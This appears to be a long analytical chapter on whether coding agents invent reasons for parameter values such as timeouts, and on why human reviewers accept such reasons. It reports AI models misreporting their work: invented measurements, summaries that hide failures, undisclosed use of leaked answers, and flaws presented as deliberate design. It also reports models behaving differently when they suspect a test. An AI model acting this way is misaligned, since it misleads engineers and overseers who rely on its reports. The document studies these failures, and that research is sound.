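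In counterfactual tests, models have cited facts that hardly affected their decisions. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026), four models decided whether to inspect safety evidence before deploying a system. In nearly all their explanations for inspecting, the models weighed probabilities against costs and benefits. Yet raising the stated probability of a problem from 10% to 70% changed how often they inspected by at most 21 percentage points.

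Tafveez then edited individual cases in which a model had decided not to inspect. Raising the probability to 70% reversed 9% of these decisions for o3, 19% for GPT-5.5, 30% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 66% for Claude Opus 4.8. Removing the cost of inspection reversed 91% to 100% of them. Tafveez chose cases where an edit could matter, so the percentages show that a factor can change a decision but don't measure how often it does in general.

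A stated reason can be faithful even if editing the input it cites barely changes the decision. A model that really weighs an outcome's probability against its severity may reach the same decision at 10% and at 70% if the outcome is severe enough. The engineer should therefore work out what the stated reason implies before making the edit. If the comment on a timeout is "3x the p99", the timeout should change whenever the p99 does. If the comment is "30 s; p99 is 10 s, so this leaves room", the timeout should stay the same when the p99 falls to 2 seconds, and the engineer would have to raise the p99 to about 40 seconds to test the comment.

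When two causes would each lead to the same choice, removing one may have no visible effect. For example, a log might show a p99 of 10 seconds while the team's guidelines recommend 30 seconds for outside services. If either is enough to make the agent choose 30 seconds, the engineer has to remove both to see the effect. The agent can also replace a missing cause, for example by timing a few requests when it finds the log empty.

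### The timeout, tested

Suppose an engineer runs the payment task 100 times with a log that shows a p99 of 10 seconds, and the agent opens the log every time. It sets the timeout to 30 seconds in 70 runs ("3x the p99"), 10 seconds in 20 ("equal to the p99, so slow calls fail fast") and 60 seconds in 10 ("6x the p99, to survive peak traffic").

Every comment passes the evidence check, because the p99 is real and the arithmetic is right. In the resampling test, 30 has a share of 0.70. The test also shows that the log did not determine the timeout by itself, since the same 10-second p99 appeared with three different multipliers, each stated with confidence. The agent may have picked a multiplier and calculated the timeout, or picked a familiar timeout and calculated the multiplier.

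The engineer now changes the p99 in the log to 2 seconds and runs the task another 100 times. The rule "3x the p99" predicts a timeout of 6 seconds, which is a shift of 3 × (2 − 10) = −24 seconds. Three possible results are:

| Timeouts after the edit | Effect on 30 s | Shift in the median | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 s in 68 runs, 2 s in 20, 12 s in 9, 30 s in 3 | 0.70 − 0.03 = 0.67 | −24 s | The agent usually calculates the timeout from the log, as its comments claim. |
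| 30 s in 68 runs, 10 s in 22, 60 s in 10 | 0.70 − 0.68 = 0.02 | 0 s | The agent chooses among familiar values, and the comments are rationalizations. |
| 10 s in 65 runs, 30 s in 25, 5 s in 10 | 0.70 − 0.25 = 0.45 | −20 s | The log influences the choice, but the agent doesn't triple the p99. |

In the second case, if the agent's new comments justify 30 seconds as "15x the p99", it has fitted the multiplier to the timeout. In the third case, the shift of −20 seconds is close to the predicted −24, but the usual timeout is 10 seconds rather than the predicted 6, so the engineer should compare the timeouts as well as the shifts. The agent probably saw a fast service and moved to a shorter familiar timeout, in which case "shorter because the API is fast" would have been a faithful reason.

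Even with 100 runs per version, the effect of 0.02 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.13, so the log could still matter in a minority of runs. The test also measures the agent's overall behavior on this task, not how any one comment came about. An effect of 0.45 means that the log made a difference in many of the runs that produced 30, but we can't tell which ones.

### A study of coding choices

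*Sample binary causal claims*, a web page with 20 examples from a larger project, includes a counterfactual test of a naming choice in code. The user had written a program with Django, a framework for building websites in Python, and asked how to list the reviews of a film. The program stored them in a field called relatedReviews. In 22 of 30 replies, the model instead wrote "related_reviews", which would cause an error because no such field exists.

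In one reply, the model's stated reason for using "related_reviews" was that the user had defined it as the "related_name". Checking the user's settings shows this is false, because the user had set the related_name option to "reviews". The investigators also removed that option and verbose_name, which was also set to "reviews". The model still used the wrong name in about 47% of runs, so the options can't be the main cause of the error.

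Other edits had larger effects. Renaming the field to the nonsense word xyzFooBar and storing the reviews in a different type of field each eliminated "related_reviews". The investigators concluded that the model was following a habit of writing such names in lowercase with underscores, the usual style in Django. Telling the model to use the exact field names cut the error rate to about 13%.

The fall from 73% to 47% is less certain than the other results. With 30 runs per version, the 95% confidence interval for the drop is about 3 to 51 percentage points. The researchers also removed both options at once, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the one the model cited.

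The examples come from CHIVE, a project to explain unexpected behavior in language models, described in *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026). CHIVE takes most of its prompts from real chatbot conversations and samples 30 replies to each. A second model flags anything surprising that occurs in at least 30% of the replies. An investigating agent then makes 5 to 15 edits to the prompt and collects 30 new replies after each. Another model answers a fixed yes-or-no question about every reply, so that the counts are comparable, and a judge scores how well the experiments support the explanation.

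For their main dataset, Karvonen and colleagues count an edit as effective if it changes the rate by at least 50 percentage points and as ineffective if it changes the rate by at most 15. They leave out everything in between, which would exclude the 73% to 47% result. They also discard edits that changed several things at once or whose effect did not recur in a second attempt. For Google's Gemma-3-27B model, they started with 4,714 prompts and ended with 1,294 tested claims.

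In another coding case, Gemma misdescribed a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 replies, saying that it returned numbers up to max when the real limit was higher. After the investigators renamed the two inputs a and b, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 replies. Renaming only max raised the share of correct replies from about 13% to 83%, and renaming only min raised it to 93%, compared with 97% for renaming both. The separate gains of 70 and 80 points add up to far more than the combined gain of 84, so one can't divide the credit for a behavior among its causes by adding up their effects.

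Most of the explanations in CHIVE come from the investigating agent, not the model under study, but the project also found reasons in models' own reasoning that failed the test. Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and always included *Phineas and Ferb*, citing the show's popularity. The show was first on the list, and when the investigators moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 replies.

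Reading a transcript is an imperfect substitute for running the experiment. Karvonen and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict from Gemma's transcripts whether each edit would change Gemma's behavior, and Claude was right about three-quarters of the time. Tools that decode a model's activations didn't improve the predictions. They advise treating causal claims based on such tools as only suggestive, but note that the tools may do better on more complex behavior.

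CHIVE shows that counterfactual tests can work on thousands of unplanned behaviors, some of them in code. However, it used chat models, mostly without tools, and the tests in its main dataset ran without step-by-step reasoning. Nobody has yet applied its method to the reasons that coding agents give for parameter values.

### Which test to use

An engineer deciding whether to keep a 30-second timeout mostly needs the evidence check. If the p99 latency is 10 seconds, the timeout is defensible even if the agent chose it out of habit. If the engineer finds no measurement, they can measure the latency and set the timeout from that, without learning why the agent wrote 30.

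Someone studying honesty needs the counterfactual test, and should apply it even to reasons that pass the evidence check.

Cost also limits who can use repeated runs. A CHIVE investigation costs $1 to $2 in fees for the investigating and judging models, not counting the cost of running the model under study. The replies in those investigations are short, whereas a coding agent may read dozens of files before it writes a timeout, so its runs would likely cost more. In a module like the one in the catalogue of AI-written code, the same 100 unedited runs could serve for all 68 fallback numbers, but each cited reason would need its own 100 edited runs. With one reason per number and an assumed 50 cents per run, the 6,900 runs would cost $3,450. A team that plans to trust an agent's comments without checking each one could instead test a small sample, starting with the values that would do the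 most damage if wrong.

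## How often do coding models give invented reasons?

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often coding agents invent reasons for parameter values. Researchers have counted related problems, such as sessions in which an agent made up a detail, or final reports that contradicted what the agent did. Their results range from about 0.2% to more than 50%, largely because they measured different things under different conditions.

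A direct study would collect every reason that agents gave for a parameter and calculate

rate = fabricated rationales / all rationales given for parameters.

The rate of fabrication depends heavily on whether it is measured per rationale or per session. Suppose that 1% of an agent's rationales are fabricated, that each session contains 20 rationales, and that the fabrications are independent. Then about 18% of sessions (1 − 0.99²⁰) contain at least one fabrication.

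The comment about Valkey compatibility came from mem0, an open-source library that gives AI agents a memory. It shows that an unsupported reason can reach a public repository. We can't estimate a rate from this one case, because we don't know how many of the repository's other comments are sound.

### Inventions in everyday work

The most realistic figures come from engineers using a model for their own work. For the Claude Mythos 5 system card, published in June 2026, Anthropic sampled 886 day-to-day internal uses of a nearly final version of the model. Claude read the transcripts and flagged problems, and Anthropic published the size of each cluster of problems.

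In 41 sessions (4.6%), the model stated an unverified guess as fact. In 16 (1.8%), it reported work as done or verified when it wasn't. In 3 (0.3%), it invented key details.

One of those three sessions concerned a credential vault, which stores passwords and access tokens. The model was helping a user look for bugs and opened a test session to see what would happen if two vaults held a token with the same name, but it did nothing further in that test session. It still wrote in its findings that the choice between the two tokens was "indeterminate", so one customer's requests could run with another customer's credentials. When the user asked whether there was any proof, the model looked again and found that the test session contained no events. It admitted that the word "implies we observed nondeterminism, when the truth is we never looked".

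An invented "3x the p99 latency" has the same flaw. A percentile implies that someone collected response times, just as "indeterminate" implied that someone had watched the system pick different tokens.

A case from the largest cluster is less extreme. A user asked the model to monitor a new release. It searched the logs for one type of error, found none, and reported that the release looked healthy, but 77,000 errors had accumulated under other names. The model had taken a measurement that was too narrow to support its claim. The equivalent for a timeout would be presenting the p99 of one kind of request as the p99 of the whole API. Anthropic labeled this case as fabrication too, so the cluster of three doesn't include every case the company considered an invention.

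These counts don't give the full rate. Claude reviewed the transcripts with two prompts, one asking for problems that were unambiguous and seemed fixable, the other for mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make and that would strike colleagues as odd. An invented p99 beside a sensible timeout doesn't look odd. To flag it, the reviewing model would have to detect that nothing in the session had read a log, and at least one of these sessions ran to more than 480 turns. In the vault case, the user's doubts had already exposed the problem.

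Even if the reviewing model missed nothing, three cases in 886 sessions are statistically consistent with an underlying rate anywhere from about 0.07% to 1%. The number of parameter choices per session may also have ranged from none to dozens.

The card for the next version, Claude Mythos 5.1, gives no counts. Anthropic writes in it that the model still often states guesses that would be easy to check as facts and exaggerates how complete its work is, but that its weaknesses are milder than those of some earlier models.

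The same card describes a change in the type of error. Biology experts who tested Mythos 5.1 found that it almost never made up citations but occasionally misrepresented what the cited work had concluded. They also found that it gave estimates without hedging and judged poorly how specific to be in laboratory protocols, which, like code, contain many specific values. If coding follows the same pattern, invented logs will become rarer, and more of the false comments will misreport the contents of a real log. A reviewer who only checks that the log exists would miss these errors.

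### Summaries of work that failed

Anthropic has also tested whether models are honest about a coding session that went badly. In the code-summary test, researchers give a model the transcript of a session with clear signs of failure and ask it to summarize the work as a status report or pull request description. Some requests begin with praise for doing a great job. The model fails if it doesn't volunteer the problems.

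According to the card for Mythos 5, earlier Claude models gave dishonest summaries more than half the time. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a commentary on the card, reports rates of 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 51.9% for Opus 4.6. The rate was 6.0% for Mythos 5, 4.6% for Fable 5 (the same model with added safeguards), and 3.7% for Opus 4.8.

The test cases are deliberately difficult. Anthropic chose transcripts from earlier training runs in which the original model had misled the user in its own summary, but these are shorter than the real sessions in which similar failures occur. Anthropic expects the test to predict which models will be more honest in use, a weaker claim than predicting how often they will mislead users.

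The test also counts only omissions, so a model that disclosed every failing test but made up a p99 latency figure would pass. The failures in the transcripts include design decisions that the agent made without approval, which could include an arbitrary timeout, but the published rates combine these with failing tests and missing features.

Anthropic measured some of the same models differently for the Mythos 5.1 card and got very different numbers. It used a classifier to find training episodes in which the model's final report contradicted what the model had done. In a set of exercises shared by several models, the classifier flagged 0.46% of episodes for Sonnet 4.6, 0.59% for Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1.

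Sonnet 4.6 misled the user in 65.2% of cases on the code-summary test and 0.46% on the classifier's measure, a difference of about 140 times. Both figures can be right, because the code-summary test uses transcripts chosen for their temptation to mislead and counts silence as a failure, while the classifier covers training episodes in general and flags only clear-cut contradictions. The two measures also rank the models differently, with Opus 4.6 doing better than Sonnet 4.6 on the summaries but worse in training.

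The Mythos 5.1 card also reports a broad audit in which another model probed Mythos 5.1 in about 4,100 simulated investigations and a judge scored its behavior. One score measures "input hallucination", which means inventing or misrepresenting file contents, tool output or earlier user messages, and would include an invented log reading. Mythos 5.1 did this significantly less than previous models and also made fewer false claims to have completed a task. But the scores are averages over scenarios that Anthropic picked to provoke problems, so they can't be used to calculate what share of comments give invented reasons. Anthropic advises using them mainly to compare models.

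Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a post by cheema on the forum LessWrong, examines the card for the newest version, Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of that model's audit transcripts, its internal activations suggested that it was treating the situation as a test and letting this affect a substantive choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. According to cheema, the card gives little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behavior. If models are more careful when they suspect a test, low audit scores for dishonesty would understate the problem in ordinary use.

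### When the facts are missing

An agent that has to set a timeout without latency data can say it has no data, or it can make some up. Two tests in the Mythos 5 card put models in a similar position. In one, the prompt refers to something that isn't there, such as a file the user forgot to attach. In the other, the user asks the model to use a tool it doesn't have.

Anthropic found that Mythos 5 made things up on 18% of the prompts with missing references, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8, 8% for Opus 4.7 and 6% for the earlier Mythos Preview. On prompts with missing tools, the rates were 13% for Mythos 5 and 5% for Opus 4.8. The company attributes these results to Mythos 5's greater willingness to attempt an answer, which also raised its share of correct answers to factual questions.

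In a third test, Anthropic asked Mythos 5 for the exact command to run a software tool that had not appeared in the model's training, and gave it no way to look the command up. Mythos 5 did perfectly, never making a confidently wrong statement. According to Digital Applied, Opus 4.6 scored 0.544 on the same test, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 0 is best.

Command options resemble parameters, but a model may detect an unfamiliar tool more easily than a missing reason. It can always produce a familiar value and comment for a timeout. People don't usually ask for the comment, so an agent with no data could leave it out.

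For *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) wrote 270 programming requests that no code could satisfy and 91 closely matched requests that could be satisfied. Some of the 270 named software packages that nobody had ever published, and others asked for things that are mathematically impossible, such as counting the distinct items in an endless stream with a fixed amount of memory. Seventeen downloadable models each answered all 361 requests once, giving 6,137 responses. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the responses and agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 138.

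The models wrote code with no basis in reality in 54% of their responses to the impossible requests, and refused in only 31%. They gave no warning in two-thirds of all the invented responses.

In 43% of the invented responses, the code could compile and run, and the only false part was a comment, a name or the surrounding explanation. Ordinary tests of the code would not catch these falsehoods.

One response came very close to a fabricated rationale. The user wrongly assumed that a processor would write 64 bytes in a single uninterruptible step, and asked gpt-oss 120B for code that relied on this. The model supported the assumption with an invented quotation from Intel's manual that such a write is "guaranteed to be atomic on all current Intel-64 processors", and wrote a data buffer that depended on it.

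The impossible requests exaggerate how often this would happen in normal work. The published breakdown implies that about 24% of responses to impossible requests ran but made a false claim in the text. In 1,547 responses to solvable requests, the judge found 70 inventions, of which only about 8 (0.5% of responses) were false in the text alone. The 0.5% figure is less certain because most of the judge's disagreements with humans concerned solvable requests.

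Setting a timeout falls somewhere between these conditions. It is an ordinary, solvable task, and a model can do it honestly without any data. But once the model starts a comment about the measured latency, it can't finish the comment honestly unless someone measured it. The 0.5% may therefore be too low for comments that cite measurements, and the 24% is probably far too high for comments in general.

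The rate of invention also depended on the request's wording. The models invented something in 43% to 44% of responses when Dasu and colleagues phrased the request as a quick question or as coming from someone learning the language. The rate was 64% when they presented the task as a routine example for internal documentation, and much of what people ask of coding agents sounds routine.

Larger models were much better at recognizing theoretical impossibilities, with the invention rate falling from 84% for the smallest group to 32% for the largest. For plausible things that don't exist, such as unpublished packages, it fell only from 88% to 61%. A measurement that nobody took belongs in this second category. However, the study included none of the leading commercial models, and the models it tested answered from memory in a single response, whereas a coding agent can see from its own session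 whether it opened a log.

### Errors in reasoning and explanations

Agents also get many things wrong before they explain anything to a user. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 400 runs in which four downloadable reasoning models tried to fix problems in real software projects. A language model extracted 76,537 checkable claims from the models' reasoning, and an AI agent then checked each claim against the original code, the task description and the relevant library documentation.

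The checking agent rejected 11.2% of the claims. People reviewed a sample of 896 rejections and confirmed 86.3% of them, which gives an estimated error rate of 9.6%. That is a minimum, because nobody looked for false claims that the checking agent had accepted.

The models were much more accurate about what the task required than about how the software worked. The checking agent rejected 5.5% of claims about requirements, 13.5% of claims about existing code and 14.7% of claims that a particular fix would work. More than half of the confirmed errors misdescribed what real code did. Only about one in nine involved something that didn't exist or was the wrong thing altogether, such as a database client setting that a model called MaxConnIdleTime when its real name was ConnMaxIdleTime.

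Of the 212 runs that solved their task, 205 contained at least one false claim in their reasoning. The newer DeepSeek model made 60% more false claims than its predecessor, and the newer Qwen model made 130% more, though both solved many more tasks. Both also wrote far more reasoning, which gave them more chances to be wrong. The share of claims that were false fell for DeepSeek and rose for Qwen.

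Most of these errors are probably honest mistakes. If an agent believes that a library times out after 10 seconds and sets its own timeout to match, its reason is wrong but faithful, like the comment based on the wrong log. The count would also tend to miss invented measurements. For example, the latency of a live payment service doesn't appear in the code or the documentation, so the checking agent couldn't confirm or reject a claim about it. The agent left 7.1% of claims undecided in this way, and Wang and colleagues did not count those as false.

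The invented latency would fail Yang and colleagues' stricter rule, and 37% of the work reports they checked had at least one claim that failed it. That figure isn't directly comparable to the 9.6% because it counts whole reports. If each report contained ten independent claims, a failure rate of about 4.5% per claim would produce it.

The explanation an agent gives after finishing a fix is closer to a rationale than its private reasoning is. *ExplainBench* (2026) tests these explanations by having another language model read them and answer multiple-choice questions about the bug and the fix. Running the code determines the correct answers. The model should answer more questions correctly when an explanation is accurate and informative.

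The study compared five agents on 297 bugs, according to Sina's *AI代码助手频繁"说谎"?* (2026), a Chinese news summary. Their average scores ranged from 0.435 to 0.597 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The agent that fixed the most bugs, trae-agent, ranked only fourth for its explanations. In one case, the agent Lingxi changed code that never ran when the bug occurred. The change had no effect on the bug, but Lingxi reported that it had fully resolved the problem.

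The reader model could answer that an explanation didn't contain enough information, so a score of 0.597 doesn't mean that 40% of the explanation was false. For questions about what the whole program should do, trae-agent's explanations were too vague in 32% of cases and misleading in only about 5%. But *ExplainBench* also found that explanations often claim a fix is correct when it isn't, so vagueness can't account for all the missing points.

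The explanations were weakest on local details. Sina reports that OpenHands, the agent with the best overall score, got 0.723 on questions about the intended behavior of the whole program and 0.353 on the same kind of question about a specific place in the code. A parameter is also a local detail, but the questions were about what the code should do or does, and none covered why an agent chose a particular number.

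Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked models to write rationales for software architecture decisions and compared them with human experts' rationales. Only about 27% of the models' arguments matched one that the experts had given (a precision of about 0.27). The researchers rated most of the unmatched arguments as helpful and only a few percent as potentially misleading, so the lack of a match doesn't mean that an argument was invented. A model can evidently produce several good arguments for a decision, but the comparison can't show whether any of them led someone to make it.

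### Leaving out the real source

Most of these studies check whether claims are true. Evidence on how often models hide the real basis of their work is scarcer.

In another test from the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic gave models problems to solve using the company's internal systems and made the answers easy to leak. The researchers knew which models had seen a leaked answer, so they could check whether those models disclosed it. Even when the instructions asked models to report leaks, Mythos 5 failed to mention them in around 25% of episodes. Describing the use of leaked information as cheating made all the Claude models less likely to mention it in their explanations. When the researchers asked directly in a follow-up message, the models admitted using it in the vast majority of cases.

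An agent that copies a timeout from a leaked solution and then presents it as its own calculation would be doing something similar. But a model has a reason to hide its use of a leaked answer that it doesn't have with a familiar number, so the 25% is probably a poor guide to ordinary timeouts. Leaving out the true source also differs from making up another one. The admissions are more encouraging. If agents are equally open about parameters, asking "Did you measure this?" would expose many invented figures, although nobody has tested that.

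Models can also give a reason for a value someone else chose. In a data analysis test, Anthropic gave models a small program with a planted flaw. The program replaced missing ages with 0, which affected 2 of the 42 people in the data and lowered the average. Opus 4.8 corrected the average, explained why, and told the user how to undo the change. Mythos 5 noticed the problem but kept the zeros, calling them a "convention" of the existing program.

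That 0 is a parameter, the value the program uses when it finds no age. Calling it a convention implies that somebody decided to treat missing ages that way, and nothing in the code showed such a decision. The reply was otherwise fairly honest, because Mythos 5 told the user that the zeros skewed the results and offered a one-line fix. The model noticed the flaws in every instance of this test, so the problem was how it described them. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 was more likely than Opus 4.8 to present flaws as deliberate design decisions, but bases this on reading the responses and gives no rate.

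### Would these studies count an invented p99?

If an agent gave "3x the p99 latency of the payment API" as its reason for a parameter value without having measured anything, most of these studies would not record it as a failure.

| Measurement | Result | Would it count the invented p99? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's everyday sessions | Invented details in 3 of 886 | Only if the reviewing model noticed that nobody had read a log |
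| Anthropic's code-summary test | 6.0% for Mythos 5 | No, because it counts problems that the summary leaves out |
| Anthropic's check of final reports in training | 0.18% for Mythos 5.1 | Only if the final report clearly contradicted the session, for example by describing a measurement |
| Dasu and colleagues, solvable requests | False only in the text in about 0.5% | Possibly, if the judge recognized that the model had no way to measure latency |
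| Wang and colleagues | At least 9.6% of claims | No, because the code and documentation can't settle it |
| *ExplainBench* | Scores of 0.435 to 0.597 | No, because the questions are about what the code does |

An agent could therefore invent a latency figure to justify every timeout and still do well on most of these measures. None of the percentages is a usable estimate of the chance that a particular comment is false.

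The figures show that invention isn't confined to artificial tests, since a leading model did it in ordinary work for engineers at the company that built it. Conspicuous inventions were rare in that work, and the reviewing model flagged guesses stated as facts about 14 times as often as invented details. If parameter comments follow the same pattern, someone checking them should expect more unchecked guesses than made-up measurements. An example of an unchecked guess is "the payment API is slow, so allow 30 seconds" when nobody has checked whether the API is slow. This prediction is uncertain, partly because a reviewing model may spot some errors more easily than others.

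The share of dishonest summaries fell from more than half to a few percent over a few Claude releases, but Mythos 5 filled in missing information more often than the models before it. A rate measured on one model may therefore not hold for the next, even if that model is more capable.

These figures don't set even a rough upper limit on how often models give reasons that are true but played no part in the choice, because such reasons would pass every test in the table.

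## Why do reviewers accept the reasons they are given?

Fabricated reasons for parameter choices are harder to catch than most other fabrications in AI-written code. The changed code doesn't show whether a comment like "3x the p99 latency of the payment API" is right, so a reviewer who doubts it has to look up the latency in a log or monitoring system, often one that another team runs.

### What running the code can catch

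In *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, Willison (2025) argues that invented functions and libraries do little harm because the program fails as soon as someone runs it. A coding agent will often see the error and fix it. He worries more about mistakes that cause no error. AI-written code usually looks excellent, with good names and "convincing comments", and he warns that this can give readers a false sense of security.

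His remedy is to run the code and watch it work. That exposes many bugs, but comments have no effect on how a program runs. If a comment cites a p99 of 10 seconds, the program behaves the same way whether or not anyone measured it.

Tests also provide little evidence about the number. To test a timeout, a developer usually replaces the payment API with a stand-in. If the stand-in replies within milliseconds, the test passes whether the timeout is 1 second, 30 seconds or an hour. If it never replies, the test confirms that the program eventually gives up, which it does at any of those values. A test that the timeout equals 30 only repeats the number. A trial with realistic delays could show that 30 seconds is too short, but not whether anyone had looked at the p99 before choosing it.

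Even a check that seems conclusive can mislead. *Package Hallucinations* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) studied invented software packages in code from models of early 2024. Anyone can look up a package in the public registry, but an attacker who notices that models keep inventing the same name can publish malware under it. The lookup then succeeds and the package installs. About 45% of the invented names came back every time the researchers repeated the prompt, so an attacker could predict them. There is no public registry of latency measurements for a reviewer to search.

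### What a check costs, and who pays

Suppose a pull request contains 20 parameters, each with a stated reason, and 5% of such reasons are false. Checking one reason takes 10 minutes, because the reviewer has to find the right dashboard, get access, choose the right service and period, and compare the figures. One in 20 of the false reasons leads to a failure that adds 8,000 minutes (about 133 hours) of work for the team, and the rest do no harm. A false reason therefore adds 8,000 / 20 = 400 minutes of work on average. All these figures are invented.

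Checking a reason is worthwhile if

chance that it is false × cost if it is > time to check it.

For the team, the expected loss from skipping the check is 0.05 × 400 = 20 minutes, twice the 10 minutes the check takes. But the failure may come months later, and other people may do most of the repair. If the reviewer bears a tenth of the loss, their expected loss is 0.05 × 40 = 2 minutes, so the check isn't worth 10 minutes of their time.

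| For all 20 reasons | Time spent checking | Expected time saved | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | 200 min | 40 min | −160 min |
| Whole team, including the reviewer | 200 min | 400 min | +200 min |

A reviewer who skips every check is therefore using their own time sensibly, and the team loses 200 minutes per pull request.

The answer depends heavily on how common false reasons are. Checking every reason benefits the reviewer only if more than 25% are false, and if fewer than 2.5% are false, it wastes the team's time as well. The available studies can't show whether the real rate is above or below 2.5%.

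Checking selectively works better than checking everything. If four of the 20 parameters account for 80% of the expected lost time, checking those four takes 40 minutes and saves 320, a net gain of 280. Checking the other 16 would take 160 minutes and save only 80, so the team is better off not checking them. Faster checks would also help. If a link to the measurement cut each check to one minute, even the reviewer would gain, since each check saves them two minutes.

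A reviewer doesn't know how likely a reason is to be false and has to guess from the pull request. A comment that cites a measurement makes the reason seem more likely to be true, even if nobody took the measurement, so checking seems less worthwhile than it is.

### Does any reason do?

A well-known experiment suggests that people sometimes respond to the mere presence of a reason. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), experimenters approached 120 adults who were about to use a copying machine at a New York university and asked to go first. Some heard only the request, while others also heard an empty reason ("because I have to make copies") or an informative one ("because I'm in a rush"). The favor counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

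| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Informative reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favor | 60% of 15 | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Large favor | 24% of 25 | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

An empty reason worked as well as an informative one when the favor was small, but no better than giving no reason when the favor was large. Langer and colleagues concluded that people follow a familiar script until agreeing takes some effort, and then pay attention to the reason's content.

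The groups were too small to support firm conclusions. In *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman calculates that the 33-point gain from the empty reason has a standard error of 14 points. The gap between small and large favors is also 33 points, with a standard error of 19. He adds that popular accounts usually leave out the large favors and present "because" as a magic word.

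*Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1985) reports three more copying-machine studies, with 82, 42 and 96 people. In one, people agreed less often when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick", so they were evidently paying attention to the reason. The other two did not reproduce the original result, though Gelman notes that Folkes used different conditions and wording. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not.

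Accepting a comment beside a timeout is a small favor, because the reviewer only has to keep reading. But "3x the p99 latency" is more like "I'm in a rush" than like an empty reason. "I'm in a rush" was a specific claim that the experimenters recited from a script and the listener couldn't check. Even for large favors, 42% of people agreed when given that reason, compared with 24% when given none, although with about 25 people in each group the difference could easily be chance.

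### Explanations for right and wrong advice

Larger experiments have tested how explanations affect people's willingness to take an AI's advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks. Two were judging whether beer or book reviews were positive, and the third was answering logic questions from the American law school admission test. The researchers picked examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone, so simply following it would give little advantage. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation.

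The explanations did not improve overall accuracy. On the beer reviews, participants were right 89% of the time with the confidence score alone and 88% with an explanation of the AI's answer. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether or not it was correct. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, this raised their accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong.

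The book reviews were an exception, because explanations improved accuracy on them by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on those reviews without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on the AI less. Reviewers could also learn to rely less on an agent's comments if the false ones were obvious, but an invented p99 isn't obviously false.

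The logic questions come closest to fabricated rationales. For correct answers, the researchers shortened the explanations in a preparation book. The book didn't defend the wrong answers, so the researchers wrote arguments to fit those, in the same tone and at similar length. Participants read these arguments when the AI recommended a wrong answer. They found out after each question whether they had been right, which a reviewer who approves a timeout may never learn.

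In a pilot study on the beer reviews, people followed wrong advice less often when the explanation also highlighted evidence for the opposite answer. A code comment normally gives reasons only for the value the agent chose. Also explaining why 10 or 60 seconds would be worse might make a reviewer think harder, but in the main study, showing evidence for both answers did not improve overall accuracy.

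### When an explanation makes checking easier

Some researchers reply that explanations in such experiments fail because they are as hard to check as the answers. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, much like the reviewer in the calculation above. They tested this on 731 people in five experiments with mazes. A simulated AI, right 80% of the time, recommended an exit. Some participants also saw its path highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

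In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the chosen exit. In smaller mazes, the path made no clear difference. The researchers' explanation is that solving an easy maze took about as little effort as checking the path. In medium-sized mazes, the format of the explanation also mattered. A written list of directions ("left, up, right, up") did not reduce mistakes compared with no explanation, presumably because following the list is tedious. Paying people more for correct answers made them more careful.

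Fok and Weld (2023) argue more generally, in *In Search of Verifiability*, that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. They sorted 29 experimental comparisons by whether the explanation allowed this. In the five where it did, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. That happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened without explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided themselves which explanations allowed verification, and they proposed the theory to account for these same results.

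Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to this kind of decision. Similarly, an engineer can keep a well-supported timeout without learning why the agent chose it. Fok and Weld also point out that a maze may have a solution even if the proposed path is invalid. In the same way, a timeout may be right even if the agent invented the p99 used to justify it.

The comment "3x the p99 latency of the payment API" resembles the list of directions, because a reviewer who reads it knows what to look up but still has to find it. A comment that also included the log file's name and the dates it covers would be closer to the highlighted path. An agent that had invented the figure would then have to invent the file too, and a reviewer could discover in seconds that the file didn't exist.

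### How closely people read AI-written code

A reviewer can also accept a reason without reading it. For *The Vibe Paradox*, Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) recorded 11 students in two 20-minute programming sessions each. In one session, the students used GitHub Copilot Chat, which proposes changes for the programmer to apply. In the other, they used Cursor's agent, which edits the files itself. Each student worked once on their own project and once on unfamiliar code.

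The researchers divided the sessions into cycles that ran from one prompt to the next. With the chat tool, students read the code in 62% of cycles on the unfamiliar project and 73% on their own project. With the agent, they read it in 34% and 29% of cycles, respectively. When using the agent, they relied on the running program instead, looking at it in 83% of cycles, compared with 47% with the chat tool.

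In the most common pattern with the agent, which made up 28% of cycles, students went straight from the prompt to the running program without reading the code or the agent's account of its changes. In those cycles they would miss a comment beside a timeout, and running the program would not reveal a bad timeout unless the payment API happened to be slow at that moment. In other cycles students may have seen such comments without opening the code, because the researchers counted looking through a list of changed lines as reading the agent's output.

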